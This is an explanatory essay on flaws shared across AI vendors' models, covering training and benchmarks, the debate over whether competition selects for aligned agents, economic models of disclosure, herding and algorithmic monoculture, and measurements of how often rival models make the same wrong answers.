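# Flaws that all AI vendors share, and what buyers can learn by comparing vendors

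## What comparing AI vendors can and cannot tell a buyer

AI vendors are companies that train artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among the best known. Their customers include individuals with monthly subscriptions, firms that run a model on their own documents, and governments. Buyers choose among vendors much as they choose other software, by running a trial, asking colleagues, or looking at a leaderboard. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score on a common test or by users' votes.

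Comparing AI vendors shows a buyer how their products differ. This works well when one vendor's product has a flaw that its rivals' products lack, because the buyer can choose a rival. A flaw shared by all the main vendors' products is harder to deal with. There is reason to expect shared flaws in AI, since the leading vendors use similar data and methods and work toward similar tests.

### How vendors make and test a model

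An AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its development begins with pretraining, in which engineers train it to predict each fragment of text from the fragments before it. Much of the text comes from the public web, and the rest includes books and computer code. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, along with the errors and prejudices in the text. Each vendor filters its own collection of text, but the collections overlap because they all draw on the same public web.

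The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers correct this in post-training. People write sample answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer, and then adjust the main model toward answers that score well. Much of the feedback is automatic. A program can run a model's code to check whether it works, and one AI model can grade another against a list of written principles. Blind spots in the feedback carry over into the product. If raters tend to prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, every vendor that hires such raters will train its model to sound confident, without intending to.

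Vendors then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One widely used set, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), holds about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Its answer key supplies the ground truth, meaning correct answers determined independently of the models being tested. Letters and summaries have no answer key, so testers often use another model to judge them. Vendors also employ people to try to provoke harmful behaviour before release, and some invite outside evaluators. A fault that none of the usual tests measures can pass every vendor's checks.

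### The claim that buyers select for good behaviour

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thought it unnecessary. In a social media post of 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs already have a strong incentive to build aligned agents: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, and an aligned model does what its users intend.) Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also argued that day that companies can solve safety problems themselves without new laws, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg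 says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

The idea predates the post. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* bases it on the observation that companies that ignore their customers generally lose out to companies that don't. The essay makes this conditional on somebody first solving the technical problem of alignment. Customers can reward a vendor for using an existing method, but their preferences alone don't produce one. Similarly, *Want to win the AGI race?* argues that people will demand confidence in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) before they let anyone deploy it, and that no vendor could place a model throughout the economy without reliable assurance that it will not break the law.

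Zuckerberg cited Meta's own conduct as evidence. He said the company held back Muse, its AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its competitors. This is one company's account of a single delay, and it concerns problems Meta already knew about.

Zuckerberg's post relies on differences between products. He wrote that trust and alignment are the capabilities that "will differentiate agents and models", and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". A lab can fall behind only if a rival does better. If every lab's agent misbehaves in the same way, no lab loses customers to another because of it. Zuckerberg also argues that labs face heavy liability for harm. This argument does not depend on a better rival, because a court can award damages whether or not competing products would have done the same damage. But the *International AI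 Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that private incentives to prevent harm weaken when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of it falls on people who did not buy the product.

### Own flaws, unequal flaws and equal flaws

How much a buyer can do by choosing depends on how a flaw is spread across the market.

Suppose vendor A's model sometimes reveals one customer's address to another, while B's and C's models never do. This flaw is A's own. A careful trial exposes it, and a buyer can escape it by switching to B or C. In this case, the market works as Zuckerberg describes.

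Suppose instead that all three models invent legal citations, but A does so in 5 answers out of 100, B in 3 and C in 1. Comparing them still helps, because the buyer can choose C. But comparison cannot get the buyer a rate lower than C's. Whether C's vendor would profit from reducing that rate further is a hard question about vendors' incentives.

If 3 in 100 answers from each of the three vendors contain invented citations, comparing the vendors on this flaw won't help a buyer choose between them, and switching won't reduce the rate.

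Incidents come to light one company at a time, so a flaw that all vendors share can look like a flaw in just one. Amodei made this point at a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post, saying that companies are tempted to call a competitor unsafe after an accident when they would do better to look at their own record: "I'm sure we're not perfect." A buyer who switches vendors after an incident may be moving to one that has the same flaw but has not yet had an accident.

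Real products mix these cases. Suppose a buyer gives the same 100 tasks to three vendors. Vendor A fails 12, B fails 10 and C fails 9. All three fail the same 8 tasks.

| Vendor | Failures in 100 tasks | Common to all three | Other failures | Common failures as a share of the vendor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| C | 9 | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Switching from vendor A to vendor C cuts failures from 12 to 9, but 8 of those 9 are common to all the vendors. Even a buyer who knew in advance which vendor to use for each task could not get below 8. The share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong is called the group's all-wrong rate.

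The last column shows that the better the vendor, the larger the share of its remaining failures that no rival could have avoided. Competition removes the faults that distinguish products but leaves the ones they all share. B and C differ by only one task in 100, which could easily be luck, so this buyer cannot be sure that C is better than B.

Two vendors with the same failure rate may fail on different tasks. If each fails on 10 tasks in 100 and they have none of those failures in common, switching vendors would not reduce the average failure rate, but a buyer who used both would see them disagree on 20 tasks and would know to check those. How much a buyer can learn by comparing two models' answers therefore depends on error overlap, which is how often the models fail on the same question or give the same wrong answer.

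### A proof that competition can work, and the condition it needs

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the optimistic view. It models a user, Alice, who faces several AI providers, each with its own aims. A utility function scores every combination of Alice's action and the state of the world by how much a party wants it. The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions, plus a constant, is within a small distance ε of Alice's, though no single provider's has to be.

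In one version of the game, each provider commits to a way of conversing, which represents releasing a finished model. Alice evaluates all the models and chooses the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium, where no provider gains by changing its model alone, Alice's utility is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a perfectly aligned model. Suppose her utility were lower than that. Any provider could then win her business by offering the perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so the weighted average of their utilities does not rise either. But that average tracks Alice's utility to within ε both before and after the change, so the change cannot raise her utility by more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

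Their example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each inclined to favour its sponsor's drugs. One model's bias offsets another's, and if every relevant drug company takes part, the simple average of the models' aims is the doctor's own aim. But if every sponsor also gains when the doctor prescribes some drug instead of rest or surgery, all the models share a bias towards drugs, and nothing offsets it. The average then no longer matches what the doctor wants, ε becomes large, and the guarantee is still true but very weak.

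The same condition lies behind the explanation Collina and colleagues gave for why the assumption might hold. They supposed that every vendor aims at alignment and misses at random: each model's utility function is an independent draw whose expected value is exactly the user's. With enough models the misses cancel. For |A| possible actions, |Y| states of the world and a tolerated probability δ of failure, it is sufficient that the number of models k satisfies

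k > [ln(2|A||Y|) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 415 models. Fewer may be enough in practice, since this is an upper bound on the number needed. An error that all vendors share is a worse problem than having too few vendors. If every vendor's training biases its model in the same direction, the expected value is the user's utility plus that bias, and adding models only concentrates the average more tightly around the wrong value.

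An experiment by Collina and colleagues hints at this. They produced 100 AI "personas" by rewording a prompt that asked a model to rate films as an average viewer would, then compared the results with human viewers' average ratings. The plain average of the personas did worse than the best single persona, which would be unlikely if their errors were random and cancelled out. A weighted combination cut the squared error by more than 70% relative to the best persona. But the researchers had fitted the weights to human ratings, so this gain depended on already having a record of what people thought.

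### Loss of choice and loss of detection

A flaw that all AI vendors share can hurt a buyer in two ways, which are often confused. The first is loss of choice, where the buyer sees the flaw but has no better option. People who use chatbots for research know that they sometimes state falsehoods confidently, but they can't switch to a vendor whose model never does. The second is loss of detection, where the buyer doesn't notice the flaw because every product available for comparison has it too.

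A buyer who has only used vendor A may overlook a flaw that switching to vendor B would fix. The reverse happens with chatbots' false statements, which buyers can notice but can't avoid by switching vendors.

Buyers who can't avoid a flaw by switching vendors can still complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called complaining "voice" and switching "exit". *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) builds a formal model in which voice is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets, and tests it on tweets to the major US airlines. The market for leading AI models is concentrated too, so complaints might achieve some of what switching cannot. The analogy holds only for faults that customers can see. Passengers can tell that a flight is late by checking the timetable, without comparing airlines, but for many AI tasks buyers have no similar standard to check against.

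If A, B and C give the same wrong answer on 5 of the 8 tasks that all three fail, a buyer who compares them without an answer key will see them agree and probably take that as confirmation. Matching errors like these are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

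Kim and colleagues also showed how this affects a buyer who uses one model to grade the others. They took the most accurate model from each of several companies, used its answers as the answer key, and compared the scores it gave other models with their true scores. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. Several judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. The researchers advise calibrating any such judge against correct answers, separately for each model it grades.

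Some buyers have less to compare than they think, because many firms that sell AI tools to governments build on an upstream vendor's model instead of training their own. An agency weighing three bids may therefore be looking at three products built on the same model, and asking the bidders will not necessarily reveal this. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) studied the forms on which such suppliers describe their products to public agencies. Suppliers reported that they could not disclose facts about the underlying model because they had no access to them. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), the announcement of a report written with Zurich Insurance Group, raises a related concern about whole industries, where failures could spread through systems that only seem independent.

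### What is left to compare with

When all vendors' models fail in the same way, a buyer can still compare them with something other than a model from the same market.

The most obvious comparison is with a person who does the same work. For a part of their study that had no answer key, Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairings of a résumé with a job description by hand and measured the models' errors against those ratings, while noting that such ratings are subjective. People are expensive, and they share some of the misconceptions that models picked up from human writing. Once a firm has handed a task to AI, its staff also stop practising it, and the firm gradually loses the means of checking the AI's work.

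Buyers can also check an AI product against older software, which covers a narrower range of tasks but often costs less. Mistakes in a tax program or a database query come from a programmer's error or a bad entry, so they have little reason to coincide with the mistakes of a network trained on web text. A disagreement between the two is therefore worth investigating.

Buyers can also compare a vendor's product with buying nothing, and the argument of *Want to win the AGI race?* depends on that comparison. If customers would rather go without than accept a dangerous model, vendors have a reason to fix even a flaw they all share. Zuckerberg's remark about what people won't use can also be read this way. The strength of that incentive depends on what the flaw costs the buyer relative to the value of the rest of the product. Suppose each task done correctly in the worked example is worth $10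 to the buyer. C's 91 successes are then worth $910, so even if C were free, the buyer would go without it only if its 9 failures cost more than about $101 each. If each failure costs $50, the buyer comes out $460 ahead before paying for C, and will accept all 9 failures if C's price is below that. As models become more useful, a sensible buyer will tolerate more of the failures they share.

Buyers can compare products most cleanly against an outside standard, such as an answer key, a statute, an engineering code, or what happened afterwards (whether the patient recovered, for example). This exposes flaws that every product shares as readily as flaws that only some have. Some tasks have no such standard, and for others the outcome may be known too late to be useful. The standard also has to be independent of the models being tested. If a tester saves money by having a leading model write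 the answer key, the key may contain the same mistakes as the models under test.

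## Economic models: who gains from fixing a flaw that every vendor has

A vendor can win customers by being the first to fix a flaw that all vendors share. If every leading model invents legal citations, law firms have a reason to switch to the first vendor whose model stops doing so. The optimistic view that competition will remove shared flaws therefore depends on whether any vendor expects to earn enough by moving first.

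A simple formula sets out the terms of that decision:

gain = N·s·m·T − C − L

N is the number of buyers who now use rival products, and s is the share of them who notice the fix and switch because of it. The vendor earns a margin of m dollars a month on each new buyer for the T months that rivals need to copy the fix. C is the cost of the fix, and L is the profit on sales the vendor loses if the fix lowers its score on a ranking that other buyers consult.

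As an illustration not based on any real vendor, suppose N = 1,000,000, s = 2%, m = $10, C = $500,000 and L = 0. The fix attracts 20,000 buyers, who bring in $200,000 a month. If rivals take six months to copy it, the vendor earns $1.2 million and comes out $700,000 ahead. If they take one month, it earns $200,000, for a net loss of $300,000. It breaks even if they take two and a half months.

The formula is crude. It assumes that all the switchers arrive at once and that the extra profit ends when rivals catch up, though customers who dislike moving may stay for years. But it does show that a fix can be worth less to the vendor than to everyone together. Suppose each of the million buyers would value the fix at $1 a month. Once all the vendors have it, buyers gain $12 million a year, yet no vendor will spend the $500,000 if rivals can copy the fix in a month. Fast copying helps buyers once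 a fix exists, but it may also keep any vendor from making one.

### What a fix costs

Some shared flaws are much cheaper to remove than others. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied what it takes to make it unlikely that a group of classifiers, all trained on a single dataset, will all misjudge the same person. Classifiers are programs that sort cases into two classes. Sometimes the shared failure comes from random choices in training, and retraining on the same data with different random choices can remove it. In other cases, no classifier could learn the right answer from the data, and the only remedy is more data.

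They illustrate the second situation with a rare group of qualified people who make up a fraction p of the population. The chance that a dataset of n people includes none of them is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, that chance is about 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 people, and 1% takes about 4,600. This is a worst-case result about simple classifiers, so it doesn't give the cost of fixing a language model. It suggests that C and T may rise together, because data that is expensive for one vendor to collect will also take its rivals time and money to collect. A fix with C = $2 million and a twelve-month lead would still earn $400,000 on the figures above.

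L can outweigh the gain from a fix that works. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that can answer 80 of them correctly and guesses on the other 20 will score about 85. After its vendor trains it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, it scores 80. If the vendor loses 12,000 other customers for six months because of the lower score, L is $720,000, and the $700,000 gain becomes a $20,000 loss.

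### Flaws that buyers cannot see

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a good that buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as one they can judge only by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is an example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that the customer still worries after the repair is done and paid for.

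An AI model can be any of these kinds of good, depending on the task. A buyer can measure its speed in a trial, and will discover faulty code when the program crashes. But if a model leaves a drug interaction out of a summary of a patient's records, the doctor may never find out, since patients get better or worse for many reasons. For a flaw like that, s is close to zero, however serious the flaw. In the table, only s varies, and the other illustrative figures stay the same (N = 1,000,000, m = $10, C = $500,000, L = 0).

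| Share of rivals' buyers who notice and switch | Extra profit per month | Months of lead needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | 1 |
| 2% | $200,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | 10 |
| 0.2% | $20,000 | 25 |

The comparison with car repair is imperfect because a dishonest mechanic knows that the car did not need the part, while an AI vendor often does not know which of its model's answers are wrong. Even an honest vendor may be no better able than its customers to say how often the fault occurs.

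### Disclosure, and when silence looks bad

If a vendor fixes a flaw that buyers can't see, it can tell them about the fix. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that voluntary disclosure can reveal the quality of every seller, even one that stays silent. Suppose three vendors have error rates of 2%, 6% and 10%, and buyers don't know which is which. If all three stay silent, buyers expect 6% from each, so the vendor with the 2% rate gains by publishing it. Buyers then expect 8% from each of the other two, so the vendor with the 6% rate gains by publishing too. That leaves one silent vendor, which buyers can infer is the worst.

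If this argument held for AI products, a vendor with a fix would only have to announce it, and rivals who said nothing would lose customers. But the argument requires a firm that is better than buyers expect, because that firm publishes first. Suppose three vendors all have an error rate of 8%. Publishing that figure changes nothing if buyers already know it, and if buyers think the rate is 3%, the first vendor to publish looks worse than its silent rivals. All three would still publish if buyers assumed the worst of any silent vendor, but buyers can't suspect a flaw they haven't thought of.

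The argument also assumes that a firm may keep quiet but cannot lie. If nobody can check an error rate, the vendor with 8% can advertise 1% as easily as a vendor that has achieved it. Sensible buyers then ignore both claims, and s falls towards zero even for a real fix. A trusted independent test is therefore worth most to a vendor that has already solved the problem, and the others have no reason to pay for one.

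### Buyers who learn about the flaw and stay where they are

Buyers may also believe a warning and still not switch. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, observe that firms hide unattractive facts that they could reveal at almost no cost. In one survey they cite, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. If all buyers were fully rational, firms could not keep hiding such facts, because buyers would assume that a hidden price was high, as Grossman and Milgrom argued. Gabaix and Laibson show that firms can keep hiding them when some buyers don't think about the hidden attribute.

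Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras and warns the public about Hilton's charges. Guests who heed the warning can avoid Hilton's extras by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi, which costs them $10 in inconvenience. They then get a $100 room for $90 in total, so they stay at Hilton. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, because Transparent's campaign helps Hilton's customers without winning any of them over. In their model, hotels can keep hiding the charge when the share of unaware customers exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the highest price hotels can charge for them, which here is $10/$20,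 or half.

Something similar could happen to a vendor that warns lawyers about invented citations. Suppose it charges $25 a month for a model that doesn't invent them, and a rival charges $20 for one that does. A lawyer who uses the rival's model and knows about the flaw can check every citation. If checking takes $3 worth of time a month, the rival's model still costs less, at $23 in total. If it takes $30 worth, the lawyer switches. The warning wins customers only when working around the flaw costs more than the $5 price difference.

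The analogy is loose, because Hilton makes money from its hidden charges while an AI vendor earns nothing from a false citation. The rival in this example is cheaper only if skipping the fix saves it money that it passes on to customers. Gabaix and Laibson also expected unaware buyers to learn with experience, so any particular charge would tend to become less hidden over time. But they thought new customers, forgetfulness and newly invented charges would keep the general practice going.

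### What relative scores filter out

Much of the economics of comparison comes from the study of pay. An employer sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort, and luck affects the results. Suppose vendor i's measured failure rate is

xᵢ = c + dᵢ + uᵢ,

where c is the part common to every vendor, dᵢ is the part due to that vendor's own choices and uᵢ is chance. Subtracting one vendor's rate from another's gives (dᵢ − dⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ). The common part has dropped out.

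Comparing salespeople helps an employer because a recession hurts all of them, and the comparison keeps the employer from punishing anyone for it. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), derived this from the general rule that an extra signal is worth using in a contract only if it carries extra information about what the worker did. A colleague's results carry such information when the same outside conditions affected both people. His earlier article, *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), concluded that "Competition per se is worthless" and that competition between workers is useful only as a way of extracting information.

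Unlike a recession, which firms can't control, the common part of AI vendors' performance includes flaws they could remove if they tried. Holmström warned of a comparable problem with oil executives. They don't set the price of oil, but removing its effect from their pay would distort investment and other decisions that should take the price into account. He also noted that comparing people who work together may lead them to collude. A handful of AI vendors might reach the same result without discussing it, if each expects that fixing a common flaw would start an expensive race that leaves their relative positions unchanged.

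Relative scores reward a vendor that is the only one to fix a common flaw. If its failure rate falls from 10% to 4% while its rivals stay at 10%, any comparison will show the difference. Once the rivals catch up, the difference disappears, and all the vendors have paid for the fix without ranking any higher than before. An absolute score would still show the improvement.

### Sharing the blame

The formula assumes that a vendor's managers maximise its profit, but managers also care about their own reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may rationally ignore valuable information of their own and copy other managers' investment decisions, because the labour market judges a manager less harshly for a mistake that others also made.

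A manager could leave a shared flaw unfixed because a failure that rivals share does less damage to the manager's standing than one that rivals avoid. In an example with invented numbers, leaving the flaw alone carries a 10% chance of a public incident, which does 1 unit of damage because rivals have the same flaw. An unusual fix carries a 5% chance of going wrong and lowering the product in the rankings while rivals' products don't drop, which does 10 units of damage. The expected damage is 0.1 from leaving the flaw and 0.5 from trying to fix it, so the manager leaves it, even though the fix halves the chance of trouble.

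Scharfstein and Stein argued that this kind of imitation requires able managers to receive correlated information. If good forecasters tend to see the same signs, acting like the others is evidence of being a good forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the article, showed that the model produces herding even without that correlation, except in degenerate cases. Managers at different vendors may therefore imitate each other even when they have reached their views independently. Buyers can do the same, since a procurement officer who picks the best-known vendor and suffers a failure can point to all the other organisations that chose it.

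### When every buyer chooses the same algorithm

Buyers can also end up worse off as a group even when each chooses sensibly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single algorithm vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. They proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither bought it.

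The reason is easiest to see with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If one firm uses the algorithm, the other prefers its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is better than the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first hire. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the second firm becomes indifferent between using it and using its own evaluator against a rival that has the algorithm. The firm would be better off if both used human evaluators, because a rival with the algorithm takes better candidates. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm strictly prefers to buy it, yet both end up worse off than if they had both used human evaluators.

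The result depends heavily on the two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another such model, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing an algorithm has no effect. With 15 candidates and a certain kind of random error, a firm can do better by using its competitor's algorithm than by using an equally accurate evaluator of its own.

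The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire is about 0.551 when all the firms use the algorithm and about 0.552 when none does. In another example the loss is about 4%. They point out that losses of this size are hard to notice. The losses can also occur without a sudden shock.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. For any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advice, the total value of the hires in equilibrium is at least half of the best achievable total. The proof divides the best possible set of hires into candidates whom earlier firms would have taken in equilibrium and candidates who would still have been available. If the candidates already taken account for at least half of the value, the equilibrium hires include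 them and are worth at least that much. Otherwise the available candidates account for more than half, and the firms could have obtained about that much by switching to the advice they use in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms must already have at least as much.

For shared flaws, an important assumption behind this bound is that a source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Random mistakes satisfy this assumption, but a systematic bias may not, as when an algorithm reliably ranks people with a gap in their employment below weaker candidates without one. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if a source of advice can violate the assumption without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. They also assume that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had allowed a bad hire to cost more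 than the person produces, and they found cases where the best outcome is positive but the equilibrium outcome is negative. The limit of one half is therefore little reassurance in work where a wrong answer does damage, as it can in medicine.

### The reply to the critics of monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper helped start a debate about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the term to different systems built from shared components, which is closer to the situation of rival AI vendors. In its experiments, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same individuals. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model to the task.

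In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden question how serious the problem is. They address the best-known objection, that people whom a common algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. They answer that the number of jobs does not depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. The ten may be different people, but it is not obvious that leaving out one group is more unfair than leaving out the other. They also see an advantage in monoculture, since discrimination can be easier to detect and remove in a single ranking than in the combined effect of ninety.

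That reply works for a fixed number of jobs, where one candidate's loss is another's gain, but not for flaws in answers. If every vendor's model gives the same wrong dose for a medicine, one patient's wrong dose does not help another patient get the right one, and a patient whose doctor uses a different model is no better off.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that many independent algorithms hold more information than one. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, with each algorithm's estimate of a candidate's value equal to the true value plus random error. Firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt it would be practical to build. They add that real algorithms make correlated errors, partly because they learn from overlapping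 data, so the advantage of having many is smaller than the models suggest. This weakens the case against relying on one vendor, but it also makes using several a less effective way to escape a shared flaw.

Another objection, which they consider perhaps the most compelling, is that when everyone learns from the same record, an option that does badly at first through bad luck may never get another chance. In their simulations, 1,000 people in turn chose between two options, always taking the one with the better results so far. When the people were divided into groups that did not see each other's results, society identified the better option more often. The same could happen with products. If every buyer uses a model with the same fault and nobody tries another approach, no one collects the evidence that it would have been better.

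They respond to the worry about information by arguing that market forces limit the damage. If all of a firm's competitors rely on one algorithm, the firm can look for good candidates whom the algorithm has overlooked. This is the first-mover argument applied to a buyer instead of a vendor, and it holds only if the firm can obtain independent information and learn how its choices turned out.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) offers some support. It simulates a freight market where prices, capacity and ratings respond to what AI agents do on behalf of shippers. The agents reached an extreme consensus on the first day, and whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions. When a popular carrier runs out of trucks, agents have a reason to try another. Popular AI models seldom run out of capacity, so the pressure to diversify would have to come from prices or ratings, and ratings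 cannot reflect a flaw that the raters don't see.

### When vendors fix a shared flaw without outside pressure

Rearranging the formula gives the least that a vendor needs in order to profit from moving first:

T > (C + L) / (N·s·m)

A vendor that fixes a shared flaw first profits only if its lead over rivals lasts until revenue from new customers covers the cost of the fix and any lost sales. This is most likely when buyers discover the flaw in ordinary use, as with code that does not run, or when they know about it and an independent test measures it. If buyers can easily work around the flaw once warned, they will stay with their present vendor. The rankings they consult must also not penalise the fix, and someone at the vendor must be willing to take responsibility for a product that differs from everyone else's.

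Some fixes are profitable even if rivals copy them at once, because they attract buyers who had not been using any model, such as a hospital worried about invented test results. These buyers stay in the market after the other vendors catch up. Suppose a fix brings in 10,000 new buyers at $10 a month and three vendors share them equally. Over two years each vendor earns $800,000, which is more than the $500,000 cost. Each vendor would still prefer that another go first and pay to work out the solution, so the fix may come late.

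The flaw may also hurt the vendor's own work. If its engineers use the model and lose $100,000 worth of time a month to its mistakes, a $500,000 fix pays for itself in five months, whatever rivals and customers do. This gives vendors more reason to fix faults in programming than faults in, say, advice to tenants, which their staff rarely rely on.

The remaining possibility is a buyer large enough to pay for the fix directly. A bank that loses $2 million a year to an error that all vendors share can offer one vendor $600,000 to remove it, which covers the vendor's cost even if every rival copies the fix the next day. The bank has to know that the error exists, be able to check that the vendor has removed it, and accept that its competitors will benefit for free.

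## Measurements: how often models from different vendors make the same mistake

Benchmarks give every vendor's model the same questions, so their results record the mistakes that models share. Leaderboard rankings show only total scores, so researchers measure error overlap by comparing the models' individual answers.

### Agreement on right answers and on wrong ones

Two accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are independent. In that case, two models with 90% accuracy are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions, and two with 50% accuracy are both right on 25%. A high rate of agreement may therefore mean only that both models are accurate.

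One remedy is to look only at the questions that both models get wrong. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so if the second model chooses among them at random, it has a one in three chance of matching the first model's answer. With ten options, the chance is one in nine.

This baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be picked, which is seldom true. Suppose 80% of the models that miss a question pick one option and 10% pick each of the other two. Two unconnected models that both miss the question will then pick the same wrong option 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. A rate above one third shows that the errors are not random picks, but it doesn't show that the models share a defect.

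On yes/no questions the measure is useless because two wrong answers always match, but researchers can still count the questions that every model gets wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four vendors about ten features of 300 writing systems, for up to 3,000 yes/no questions. All four models were wrong on 172 of them, or about 6%.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

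Kim and colleagues took the models' answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, runs the first, where most questions have ten options. The second is Stanford University's HELM, which uses the four-option MMLU questions and includes many models that vendors offer only as a paid service.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random picks | Pairs of models above that baseline |
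|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

Some pairs were nearly identical. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A buyer would have learned almost nothing by comparing them.

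For a third dataset, the researchers had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions (1,800 pairs). They measured the models' errors against their own ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the researchers' ratings, because if a researcher was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model will seem too generous on it.

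Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models overlap most. Regression estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to the overlap, with the other features held fixed. Their estimates imply these rates of matching wrong answers for models with different architectures.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, both one standard deviation below average accuracy | 39% | 52% |
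| Different companies, both of average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same company, both of average accuracy | 46% | 62% |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 45% | 74% |

On HELM, accuracy affects how much two models' mistakes overlap far more than sharing a company does. The mistakes of two strong models from rival companies overlap more than those of two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company has a slightly larger effect than accuracy, and sharing an architecture adds another 8 percentage points. In the résumé ratings, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from zero. The regressions explain between 34% and 61% of the variation, so much of the overlap between particular pairs remains unexplained. Still, a buyer who shortlists only the strongest model from each vendor will probably pick models whose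 mistakes overlap more than average.

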